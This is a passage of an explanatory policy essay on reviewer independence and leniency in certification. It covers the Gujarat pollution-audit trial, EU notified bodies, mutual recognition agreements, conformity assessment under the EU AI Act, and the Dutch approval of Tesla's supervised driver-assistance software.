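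These replies matter because the test ended before anybody issued a final certificate. The application would presumably have failed at the factory visit, since there was no factory. The reporters didn't choose the certifiers at random or send them all the same dossier, so the test cannot show what share would have passed the implant. It does show that some certifiers competed for business by promising an easy review. A committee of British MPs was hearing similar accounts at the time, and in UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012) it warned of evidence that manufacturers were seeking approval in the least stringent member states.

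### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make reviewers stricter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

Under the rules, auditors needed specified qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Because of this gap, Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

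The researchers ran a two-year trial on 473 plants with the regulator's cooperation. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the original audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

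The researchers also re-checked readings in the control group without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that looked very clean would have attracted attention. Under the new arrangements, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

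Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants where they were randomly assigned and re-checked than at plants that had hired them directly. So the main problem was not a lack of skill or equipment, and better training alone would probably have achieved little.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it did not measure how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency among plants would still be valuable to an auditor unless assignment was random. Random assignment at the old price would have sent auditors to do work that the fee did not cover. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped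 separately.

The outcome also required a regulator that acted on reports of high pollution. Gujarat's regulator could close plants or cut off their electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, which may be why the dirtiest plants responded most. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers later promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

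### Checking the reviewers themselves

Random assignment isn't always possible, and someone still has to decide which certifiers are fit to be on the list. One approach is peer assessment, in which certifiers or the authorities that supervise them examine one another. Europe moved this way after the hip implant affair. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2012), Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, noted that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since the system began. Its members accepted stronger, harmonised surveillance by governments and the European Commission, and made a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for themselves. Under a regulation the Commission adopted in September 2013, officials from other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies.

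Involving the other countries makes sense because their patients receive the devices that a lenient certifier approves. But each assessor will be assessed in turn, and may go easy on a colleague in the hope of similar treatment. Some bodies did lose their status. Clinica's *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (2013) listed four withdrawals and one suspension, and counted 75 bodies still working under the main device directive. One of the withdrawals was EVPU's, but it covered powered implants such as pacemakers, so it may have had nothing to do with the hip test.

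A permanent oversight board is the more ambitious option. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was barred from inspecting, who mostly audited foreign companies. They propose a similar board for AI, which could discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit.

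The case for forcing companies to change auditors regularly is less certain. A new auditor may notice what the last one had stopped seeing, but also has to learn how the company works. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor had not prevented false reports, which suggests that rotation does little when the company chooses the replacement.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for the most capable AI models. This would be a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also standardise the terms on which companies hire auditors, so that companies couldn't shop around for favourable terms, and require a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They think it is urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors, but have not settled on one.

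Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board to keep revising the audit standards. ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image input and image generation in about a year, and an audit standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what the later one could do.

### Cost, scarcity and capture

The reformed audits in Gujarat cost almost twice as much as the old ones, not counting the re-checks. Research funds paid for them, so the trial did not settle who would fund such a pool permanently. A levy on developers is the obvious option, but a flat levy would burden small companies most. Re-checking one review in five at full depth would add about a fifth to the cost of reviewing. That seems affordable for a short test of a hiring tool and harder to justify for an examination that takes months.

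A more serious objection is that qualified reviewers may be scarce. Random assignment works when the reviewers on the list are roughly interchangeable, as pollution auditors with the same instruments are. If only a handful of teams can competently test whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, picking at random from a longer list would often produce a worse review. Waiting periods and bans on selling other services would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their staff or subcontract specialist work, and that accreditation come in tiers with separate endorsements for particular specialties. A regulator could then pick at random among the teams qualified for a given task, even if there were only three.

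The overseer may also become too close to the industry. Manheim and colleagues note that regulatory capture has affected pharmaceutical standards. They think an AI board could learn from such failures, but this is more a hope than a way to prevent capture. A board would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the AI companies. Publishing the board's inspections of reviewers would at least let outsiders notice if it never found anything wrong.

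Reviewers that are independent of the company can still have blind spots. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition software, and its income didn't depend on vendors' approval. Yet Raji and colleagues point out that it failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups, until an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to them. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

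### From pollution to AI

The incentives apply to AI more clearly than the measured effects do. AI developers commonly choose their reviewers, pay them and influence what they may publish, and there is no obvious reason why software reviewers would resist this pressure better than factory auditors. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and there seems to be no comparable trial of AI reviewers. The closest AI cases, such as those involving the compliance company Delve and Tesla's dealings with the Dutch vehicle authority, are individual disputes that can't establish how common lenient reviews are.

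Companies probably shop for lenient reviewers more often for some AI approvals than for others. A company can easily ask several certifiers to quote for a certificate about its management procedures, but taking an unreleased frontier model to three outside teams is harder because each team needs secure access and weeks of work. For such models, the more likely problem is a reviewer who depends on a few very large clients and softens a finding to keep one of them.

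Developers can also influence reviewers by limiting their access, which the plants in Gujarat mostly could not do. A pollution auditor can take samples with little help from the plant, but an AI reviewer may depend on the developer for the model, computing power and explanations of how the system works. A developer who cannot choose the reviewer can still give an unwelcome one as little access and help as possible. Random assignment would therefore need to come with fixed terms of access.

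Re-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI review. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect roughly the same answer. A second team reviewing an AI system can rerun the first team's tests, which would expose invented or carelessly recorded results but not necessarily a poor choice of tests. If the second team chose different tests, an honest disagreement could look like leniency. Paying reviewers of AI systems for accuracy would require cases with known answers, such as systems with planted faults. An overseer could mix a few of these into each reviewer's ordinary work without identifying them, although disguising them as real clients' products would take some effort.

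## Agreements between governments to accept each other's assessments

A company that sells a radio in two countries may have to pay for two rounds of tests, one under each country's rules. Governments can spare it the second round by signing a mutual recognition agreement. The United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, signed one in 1998. It covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and inspections of medicine factories. No such agreement seems to exist for AI yet, but the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* is a good guide to how one might work, because it had to account for weak reviewers on the other side.

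### From designation to suspension

Suppose an American laboratory wants to test radios for the European market. A US government body, the designating authority, first judges whether the laboratory meets the criteria for that type of product. The US then proposes the laboratory to the European side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the Europeans contest the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, it stays off the list, and a joint committee may order a check.

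Once the laboratory is on the list, it tests radios against European requirements, and European authorities must accept its results without repeating the tests. The designating authority must keep auditing the laboratory, and European officials can take part in those audits if both sides agree. Each side must normally announce changes to its rules at least 60 days ahead, which gives laboratories some time to adapt their tests.

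If the Europeans later lose confidence in the laboratory, they can object in writing, with reasons, and the laboratory can answer. A committee for the sector has 10 days to settle the matter, and the main joint committee has another 10. If neither reaches a decision, the Europeans can insist on suspending the laboratory until both sides agree on its future. The Europeans can therefore stop accepting new results within about three weeks, even if the Americans object.

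Results from before the laboratory's suspension are harder to deal with. The Europeans must keep accepting them unless a regulator decides otherwise, for example on health or safety grounds. A regulator that no longer trusts the laboratory could therefore have to decide which of many old certificates to reopen.

Regulators also keep the power to ban or recall a certified radio if they find that it may endanger people or breaks the rules, as long as they inform the other side within 15 days. But a regulator that no longer tests products has fewer ways of finding out that one is faulty. People may quickly notice that a radio overheats, but they could take much longer to notice that an X-ray program misses two in five collapsed lungs on one type of machine.

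Another clause stops approvals from carrying over from one agreement to another. If the US agreed to accept tests from a third country, the Europeans would not have to accept them unless they consented in writing. Without this rule, a product could enter Europe by passing tests in the most lenient country whose tests any of Europe's partners accepted.

### Accepting a reviewer or accepting its rules

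The 1998 agreement does not require either side to accept the other's safety standards, unless the annex for a sector provides for it. The Europeans accept the American laboratory's work, but they still decide what counts as a safe radio. Under the agreement with Switzerland that the UK government (2022) published, each side likewise accepts the other's certificates that products meet the importing side's requirements.

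A government could go further and accept a product because it meets the foreign rules. Suppose country A requires the X-ray program to have a catch rate of 90% overall, while country B requires 90% on each type of machine. If a laboratory in A tests the program against B's rules, it finds 12 catches out of 20 on portable machines and fails the program. If B has instead agreed to accept approvals under A's rules, the laboratory finds an overall rate of 95% and passes the program, and B must let it in. The laboratory may be equally careful both times, but its second review is shallow for B's purposes because a serious fault that B cares about could not make the program fail the review.

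Accepting foreign rules is more reasonable if the two sides have aligned their rules first. The European Commission treats agreements in which neighbouring countries align their laws with the EU's as separate from mutual recognition agreements, which aim to reduce the cost of testing. Some sectors also have their own arrangements. European vehicle law, which matters in Tesla's case, has its own recognition rules. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, limits recognition according to the depth of the evaluation.

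But shared rules don't guarantee equally thorough reviews. The certifiers in the hip implant investigation all worked under the same European law, yet some promised an easier review than others. The 1998 agreement addresses this by requiring foreign assessments to give assurance equivalent to that of the importing side's own procedures. This means the foreign reviewer's chance of failing an unsafe product, *d*, should be at least as high as that of the importing side's reviewer. The agreement's main text relies on audits and comparisons of methods to establish this. Giving laboratories on both sides products with the same planted faults would test it more directly.

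### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to show that "high-risk" systems meet certain requirements. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system shown to meet these requirements can then circulate throughout the EU's single market.

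Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and no outside assessor is required. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its own technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies its own design and development process. This is self-attestation, although the law sets a formal procedure for it and providers who lie risk a fine.

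The rules for biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are stricter. A provider that has fully applied official European standards can either assess itself or hire a notified body. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist, it must use a notified body. That body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, and continues to monitor the quality system, according to *Annex VII* in the Commission's edition. The provider can pick any notified body, as the makers of hip implants could. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

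Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own product law. If that law requires a notified body, the body must examine the AI requirements as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made clear that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow official standards assess their own products, they can still do so if they also follow official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

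The same regulation postponed the obligations, which would otherwise have started in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards; a public authority replaces the notified body for some public users | 2 December 2027 |
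| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling more units of the same model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without any assessment under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

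Ghanem and Al-Bander offer a way to compare these procedures by grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, a separate team inside the company 1, and an outside organisation that the company pays 2. To score 3, an auditor must have enforceable rights of access, and someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay it. Self-assessment under Article 43 would therefore score 0 or 1, and an ordinary notified body 2.

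They also calculate how badly an internal audit of an AI agent could perform. In their example, a company's own team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on logs from the provider, and the audit surfaces only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from a mathematical model and depends on assumptions such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault. It is not an estimate for self-assessment in general, but it illustrates how little a sincere internal review might catch.

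The best argument for self-assessment is probably that too few outsiders are competent to review these systems. Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for the other listed uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Requiring thousands of outside reviews before there are enough reviewers would either block useful systems or encourage a rush of certificates based on shallow reviews.

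The EU is also reusing approvals of the reviewers themselves. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices can temporarily assess AI in those products if their original designation covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, and can support the application with documents and certificates from their earlier designation. This saves time, but a body that is good at assessing implants may know little about machine learning. The amended Act therefore requires authorities to specify which types of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for, for example, image-processing systems and generative AI.

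### Foreign reviewers under the Act

*Recital 127*, an explanatory note to the Act, supports recognizing foreign bodies' assessments if those bodies meet the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with their country. It also says the Commission should pursue such agreements. *Article 39* is slightly more flexible. It lets bodies from a country with an agreement do the work of notified bodies if they either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

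In Article 39 of the EU AI Act, "equivalent" describes the foreign reviewer. The reviewer would still have to assess AI systems against European requirements, which makes this kind of recognition safer than accepting assessments made against another country's requirements. But someone has to judge whether the reviewer is equivalent, and a lenient judgement could let a weak reviewer approve AI systems for the whole EU.

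Article 39 has applied since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign of an agreement that uses it for AI. The EU's existing agreements mostly concern traditional products. In 2023 the European Commission listed agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, a European Parliament resolution from May 2026, warns that diverging AI rules could raise the cost of trade. It calls for cooperation between AI regulators in future digital trade agreements, but mentions no existing agreement to recognise AI assessments.

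The closest project is in cybersecurity, where the EU and the US committed in August 2025 to negotiating a recognition agreement. Ten months later, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them to start a work programme. It proposed beginning with a few clearly defined product categories and extending recognition only where the two sides can demonstrate equivalence. Its members would benefit from lower testing costs, but the advice still seems sensible.

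An AI agreement would be harder to write. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules partly because, it said, the technical standards were late, and a foreign laboratory cannot test against unfinished standards. An agreement would also matter less than one might expect. The EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so an American company can assess its own hiring software and sell it in Europe without any outside review.

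### Accreditation across borders

Accreditation bodies, which check laboratories and certifiers, have their own international arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set one up for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum set one up for certifiers. Accreditation bodies examine one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. A buyer in Japan can then give some weight to a German company's certificate without knowing anything about the certifier that issued it.

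An accreditation body joins such an arrangement only for particular kinds of work, so recognition of its accreditations for quality management certificates does not automatically extend to AI management certificates. To find out whether an AI management certificate has this international backing, a buyer needs to check that the certifier's accreditation covers AI management and that the accreditation body has joined the arrangement for that type of certificate.

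Governments also use accreditation within their agreements. NIST lists two accreditation bodies, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, that meet its criteria for checking US laboratories that want European recognition for their tests of radios and electromagnetic compatibility. NIST checks the accreditation bodies, they check the laboratories, and the laboratories check the products. This is a reasonable way to find an incompetent laboratory, but the certificate still rests on one examination of the radio, even though three organisations are involved.

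Public lists at least help buyers find out who did that examination. *MRA Switzerland*, from Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat (SECO), lists all the Swiss bodies that the EU recognises, and an EU database includes them too.

### Recognition among AI safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes may be the relevant reviewers for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have set up such institutes or similar bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of these institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. The network could also pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

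A network like this would probably need its members to accept some of one another's findings. A developer may be willing to show its model's internal workings and security arrangements to the institute in its own country, under that country's secrecy laws, but not to six foreign governments. Its own government may also object to sharing them abroad. If only the home institute gets deep access, the other institutes must either rely on its results or run a shallower review themselves.

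But the home institute may also have the strongest reasons to be lenient. Its government may want the developer to succeed, and foreign institutes could not easily detect a softened result. They could still repeat the tests that need only ordinary access, send staff to observe the home institute's work, and ask for a full description of its methods. If a developer forbids all three, its home institute's approval should count for less abroad.

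The institutes would also need to decide what they are accepting. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. An institute could still accept a narrower finding, such as how well a model answered a set of biology questions under stated conditions. But the institutes might draw different conclusions from the same finding, because a model that answers such questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

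The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review also differ in which models they would regulate. Their thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations during training, a ten-thousandfold difference. If countries adopted different thresholds, one country might expect to rely on a review that another had never required.

### The case for reuse

Mutual recognition can lead to better reviews as well as saving money. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, separate lighter reviews of a frontier AI company for five countries would cost the developer $1.5 million to $3 million in total, while a deeper review starts at about $1 million. One deeper review accepted by all five countries could therefore cost less than five lighter ones.

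Repeated reviews also reject more good products, because each review is another chance for a false alarm. In the earlier example, five independent shallow reviews would reject 204 of the 900 safe systems, while one deep review would reject only 45. This harms patients waiting for a useful device as well as its maker. If reviews take two months each and are done one after another, the fifth country gets its answer after ten months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

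Small companies have the most to gain, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of each test. The 1998 agreement mentions their interests. An exporter can also use a nearby laboratory and work in its own language, and the European Commission lists this among the ways that recognition saves time and money.

The shortage of skilled evaluators may be an even stronger argument for these agreements than cost, because each repeated test delays another model's first proper test. More funding cannot end the shortage quickly, since training evaluators takes years.

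Many countries also have little capacity to assess AI themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based international organisation, examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in their laws and institutions but weaker in evaluating AI, verifying compliance and holding people accountable. For example, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. For a country in this position, the realistic alternative to a foreign review may be a shallow review of its own, or none.

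But the same finding is a reason to be selective, because if most governments are weak at evaluation, accepting approvals from all of them would mean relying on many weak reviewers. The World Internet Conference report recommends coordinating evaluations to produce comparable and reviewable evidence, which would make it easier to tell good reviewers from weak ones.

The World Health Organization recommends a more flexible approach, called reliance, for medicines and other medical products. A national authority gives significant weight to an assessment by another authority it trusts, but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it, so it cannot blame the foreign approval if the product later harms patients. Reliance doesn't have to be mutual, so a small country can use a large regulator's work without offering anything comparable in return. It can also be partial, and some medical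 device regulators already work in a similar way.

A small country's regulator could ask for the full foreign report on the X-ray program, accept the results for fixed machines, and require new evidence only for portable machines and night shifts. This would cost far less than a complete review and focus the work where the original evidence was thin. However, the foreign authority would have to be free to share the report, and the 1998 agreement shows that governments are careful to protect commercial secrets even when they exchange information. The small country would also need at least one person with the time and expertise to read the report and ask for the missing tests.

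## Tesla's driver-assistance approval in Europe

European vehicle law lets one country accept another's review of an AI system, and Tesla has relied on this since spring 2026. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software takes over many driving tasks, including steering. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road, be ready to take over, and remain responsible. On 10 April RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, became the first in Europe to approve the system. By early December eleven other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval, and a committee of all 27 member countries may vote on 15 December on whether to allow the system throughout the EU.

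### The exemption for new technology

Carmakers in the EU need type approval, which means a national authority checks a type of vehicle or component against the rules before it goes on sale. In the United States, as RDW points out, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards. UN Regulation 171 contains the European rules for systems like Tesla's, in which software controls the car while the driver supervises.

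Tesla's system does not meet all of these rules. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation for RDW, explains why "end-to-end" systems have this problem. In such a system, one large machine-learning model turns sensor readings directly into commands to the car. Holding the model to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and traditional tests assume that a system behaves the same way each time, which the model may not. A programmer can write a fixed limit into conventional software, but a trained model has to learn to stay within the limit and may not do so reliably.

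Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, allows exceptions for new technologies that conflict with existing rules. An authority must approve such a technology if the manufacturer explains the conflict, describes measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and presents test results to prove it. Ford has used the same article for a hands-off motorway system.

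The exemption leaves more to the reviewer's judgement than an ordinary approval does. When a rule sets a numerical limit, two authorities that measure the same car should reach the same verdict. To judge whether a learned system is as safe as one that complies with the rules, the reviewer first has to decide what to measure, which cars to compare it with and how much data is enough. A country that accepts the approval therefore accepts the reviewer's choice of standard as well as its measurements.

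At first the approval is valid only in the country that issued it. Other countries can each accept it for their own roads without repeating the tests. Meanwhile, the first authority asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The proposal needs the support of 55% of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals expire after six months, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

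### What RDW says it did

RDW described its work in June, after the Dutch infrastructure minister explained the approval to parliament. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the review lasted more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

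RDW used Tesla's European data, but says it verified the data and did not rely on it alone. It has also said that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics, by which it seems to mean the company's American safety figures. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla had shown those figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and that researchers called them misleading.

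In its first statement on the approval, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it described the system as "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Both times, its reason was that the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly.

RDW now requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". That is a short distance for judging the risk of deaths. Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres, which is roughly right for the Netherlands. An equally safe system would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 79% chance. The clean record therefore raises the odds that the system is the safer of these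 two by a factor of only about 1.13. It is better evidence about frequent, minor crashes, although RDW doesn't explain which incidents it counts as relevant.

### Confidentiality and pressure from Tesla

In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported for Reuters in August that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep documents about the review confidential. They cited emails obtained through a public-records request. RDW told them that releasing details of its evaluation would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Experts in European vehicle-safety law said RDW was withholding far too much. RDW says it tries to be as transparent as the law allows.

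The hours and test runs that RDW has published measure the effort that went into its review. To judge how thorough the review was, an outsider would also need to know what the tests measured and what result would have made the system fail. Tesla may well have good reason to keep its software and sensor designs secret, but it is harder to see why the pass mark should be secret.

A second Reuters investigation, published in October in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. Tesla had repeatedly tried to scale back the Dutch examination and had pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the testing. Dutch staff often sent conciliatory replies that mentioned "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read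 the exchanges had concerns about RDW's impartiality.

RDW did not comment on the emails but said it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. It added that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't make its work less thorough. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

The friendly tone is weak evidence of leniency. Nobody can review an unfamiliar system for 18 months without the manufacturer's help, and Gouweleeuw and Mostert openly recommend starting close collaboration as early as possible. Tesla's influence over the methods is more worrying, because a developer that helps choose the tests can steer them away from its system's weaknesses without falsifying anything.

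Reuters also asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the studies that Tesla sent to regulators across Europe after the Dutch approval. Tesla had compared its professional engineering drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners. The professionals had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted other events, such as honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and failing to use the indicators. The researchers considered hard braking a reasonable but imperfect proxy for danger, and honking and indicator use poor ones. All seven said the studies provided no evidence for Tesla's central claim that the system prevents fatal crashes.

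This criticism applies to Tesla's studies and does not show that RDW made the same mistakes. But RDW also compared test vehicles that had the system with other Teslas, and it doesn't say in its explanation who drove the test vehicles. If the drivers were professionals, their skill may partly explain a good result.

Tesla has since published a more favourable figure. It says that over about 100 million kilometres in Europe, cars using the system had 4.1 times fewer accidents than cars driven manually. In October, Schock (2026, *Tesla TAD*) noted that nobody independent had checked this. The larger distance reduces the sample-size problem, but the comparison could still mislead if, for example, owners mostly use the system where driving is easy.

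### What the other countries checked

| Country | Accepted the Dutch approval | Reported checks of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | About 20 May | No testing |
| Estonia | Late May | None reported |
| Denmark | About 10 June | Review of the technical documentation |
| Belgium | About 11 June | Test programme of about 5,000 km in Flanders |
| Slovenia | Early September | None reported |
| Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia | By late October | None reported |
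| Latvia | Late October | None reported |
| Finland | 10 November | Assessment for Finnish conditions |
| Italy | About 20 November | Unclear |

The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. *Tesla launches Full Self-Driving in Lithuania* (Mannes, 2026) reports that Lithuania's transport authority confirmed its recognition, and electrive's *Tesla gets green light for FSD (Supervised) in Lithuania* (2026) gives dated updates for Estonia and Denmark. *Slovenia approves FSD Supervised and becomes Europe's sixth country to approve FSD* (Alvarez, 2026) covers Slovenia. Claims Journal lists the Czech Republic, the Thai news site RYT9 lists Croatia, and *Tesla FSD* (Tessier, 2026) lists Slovakia. Tesla itself reported Latvia's and Italy's decisions. According to Schock, Italian media had last described the transport ministry's review as still under way.

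Reports conflict on whether any of the early adopters tested the system. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, wrote in September that the first five countries had followed the Netherlands "without testing anything themselves". This is right for Lithuania, which used the Dutch approval instead of running its own testing programme, according to Electrek (2026). It is doubtful for Belgium, since *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, described the Flemish test programme of about 5,000 kilometres in late May.

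Both accounts may be partly right, because Electrek reports that the Flemish authorities had allowed Tesla to do the testing. Mannes mentions a single car. According to ClubAlfa, the Flemish minister, Annick De Ridder, signed Flanders' authorisation a day after Denmark's. That was about three weeks after Electrek had described the testing as still under way. It isn't clear whether Tesla had completed the 5,000 kilometres by then, or whether a bad result would have stopped De Ridder from signing.

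In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. A fault that frequent should show up even in a short test of 5,000 kilometres if someone is looking for it.

RDW, the Dutch authority, presented its file to representatives of all 27 countries on 5 May, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*, but this did not necessarily give them access to the test reports. Denmark's authority said it had thoroughly reviewed the technical documentation and agreed with RDW's assessment, Electrek reported, although Denmark had earlier raised objections with other Nordic countries. Its review would probably not have found a fault that RDW's tests had missed.

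No authority seems to have publicly refused to decide until it saw the full Dutch file. Finland came closest to making its decision depend on more evidence. In June, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) said it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. Basenor's *Finland May Approve Tesla FSD Before EU's October Decision*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, says Traficom wanted more information from Tesla on how quickly drivers can retake control, how the system overtakes in poor visibility, and the setting that lets it exceed the speed limit. Finland accepted the approval only in November, after Tesla tightened that setting.

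ETSC wanted other governments to be similarly careful, so on 12 June it wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the countries that had not yet accepted the approval. It argued that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that the system contributes to road safety. It also noted that US authorities were investigating the American version for running red lights and failing to warn drivers. RDW had already said that the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's American safety figures are also weak evidence that the European version is safe.

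The twelve national approvals therefore rest on one detailed review, a Danish reading of documents, some Finnish questions and perhaps a short Flemish test. Like the five approvals in the earlier example, they should not be counted as separate confirmations. The countries did nothing improper, since the law lets them rely on the Dutch review, and few small authorities could repeat 3,000 hours of testing. But if RDW missed a serious fault, most of the other authorities had little chance of finding it.

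### Changes after the approval

The system has changed a good deal since April. In early October Tesla agreed with the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, to rename it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, so that buyers would be less likely to expect a self-driving car. Germany then backed EU-wide approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

The original version let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. By November Tesla had cut this margin to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, according to Jakobi. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns them earlier if they stop paying attention.

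A smaller margin also limits the harm from misread signs. If the car reads a 50 km/h sign as 70 and the driver has chosen the largest margin, the car will now go at up to 77 km/h, compared with 105 under the old setting.

The 50% margin was a deliberate feature, so RDW presumably knew about it and considered it acceptable with a responsible driver at the wheel. The later cut therefore suggests that RDW's tests didn't miss the margin, but that RDW applied a more permissive standard than several other authorities would have. This is a risk whenever a reviewer has to decide what counts as equivalent safety. Countries that accepted the approval in May and June also accepted the larger margin, while those that held back, including Finland and Germany, got a more cautious product.

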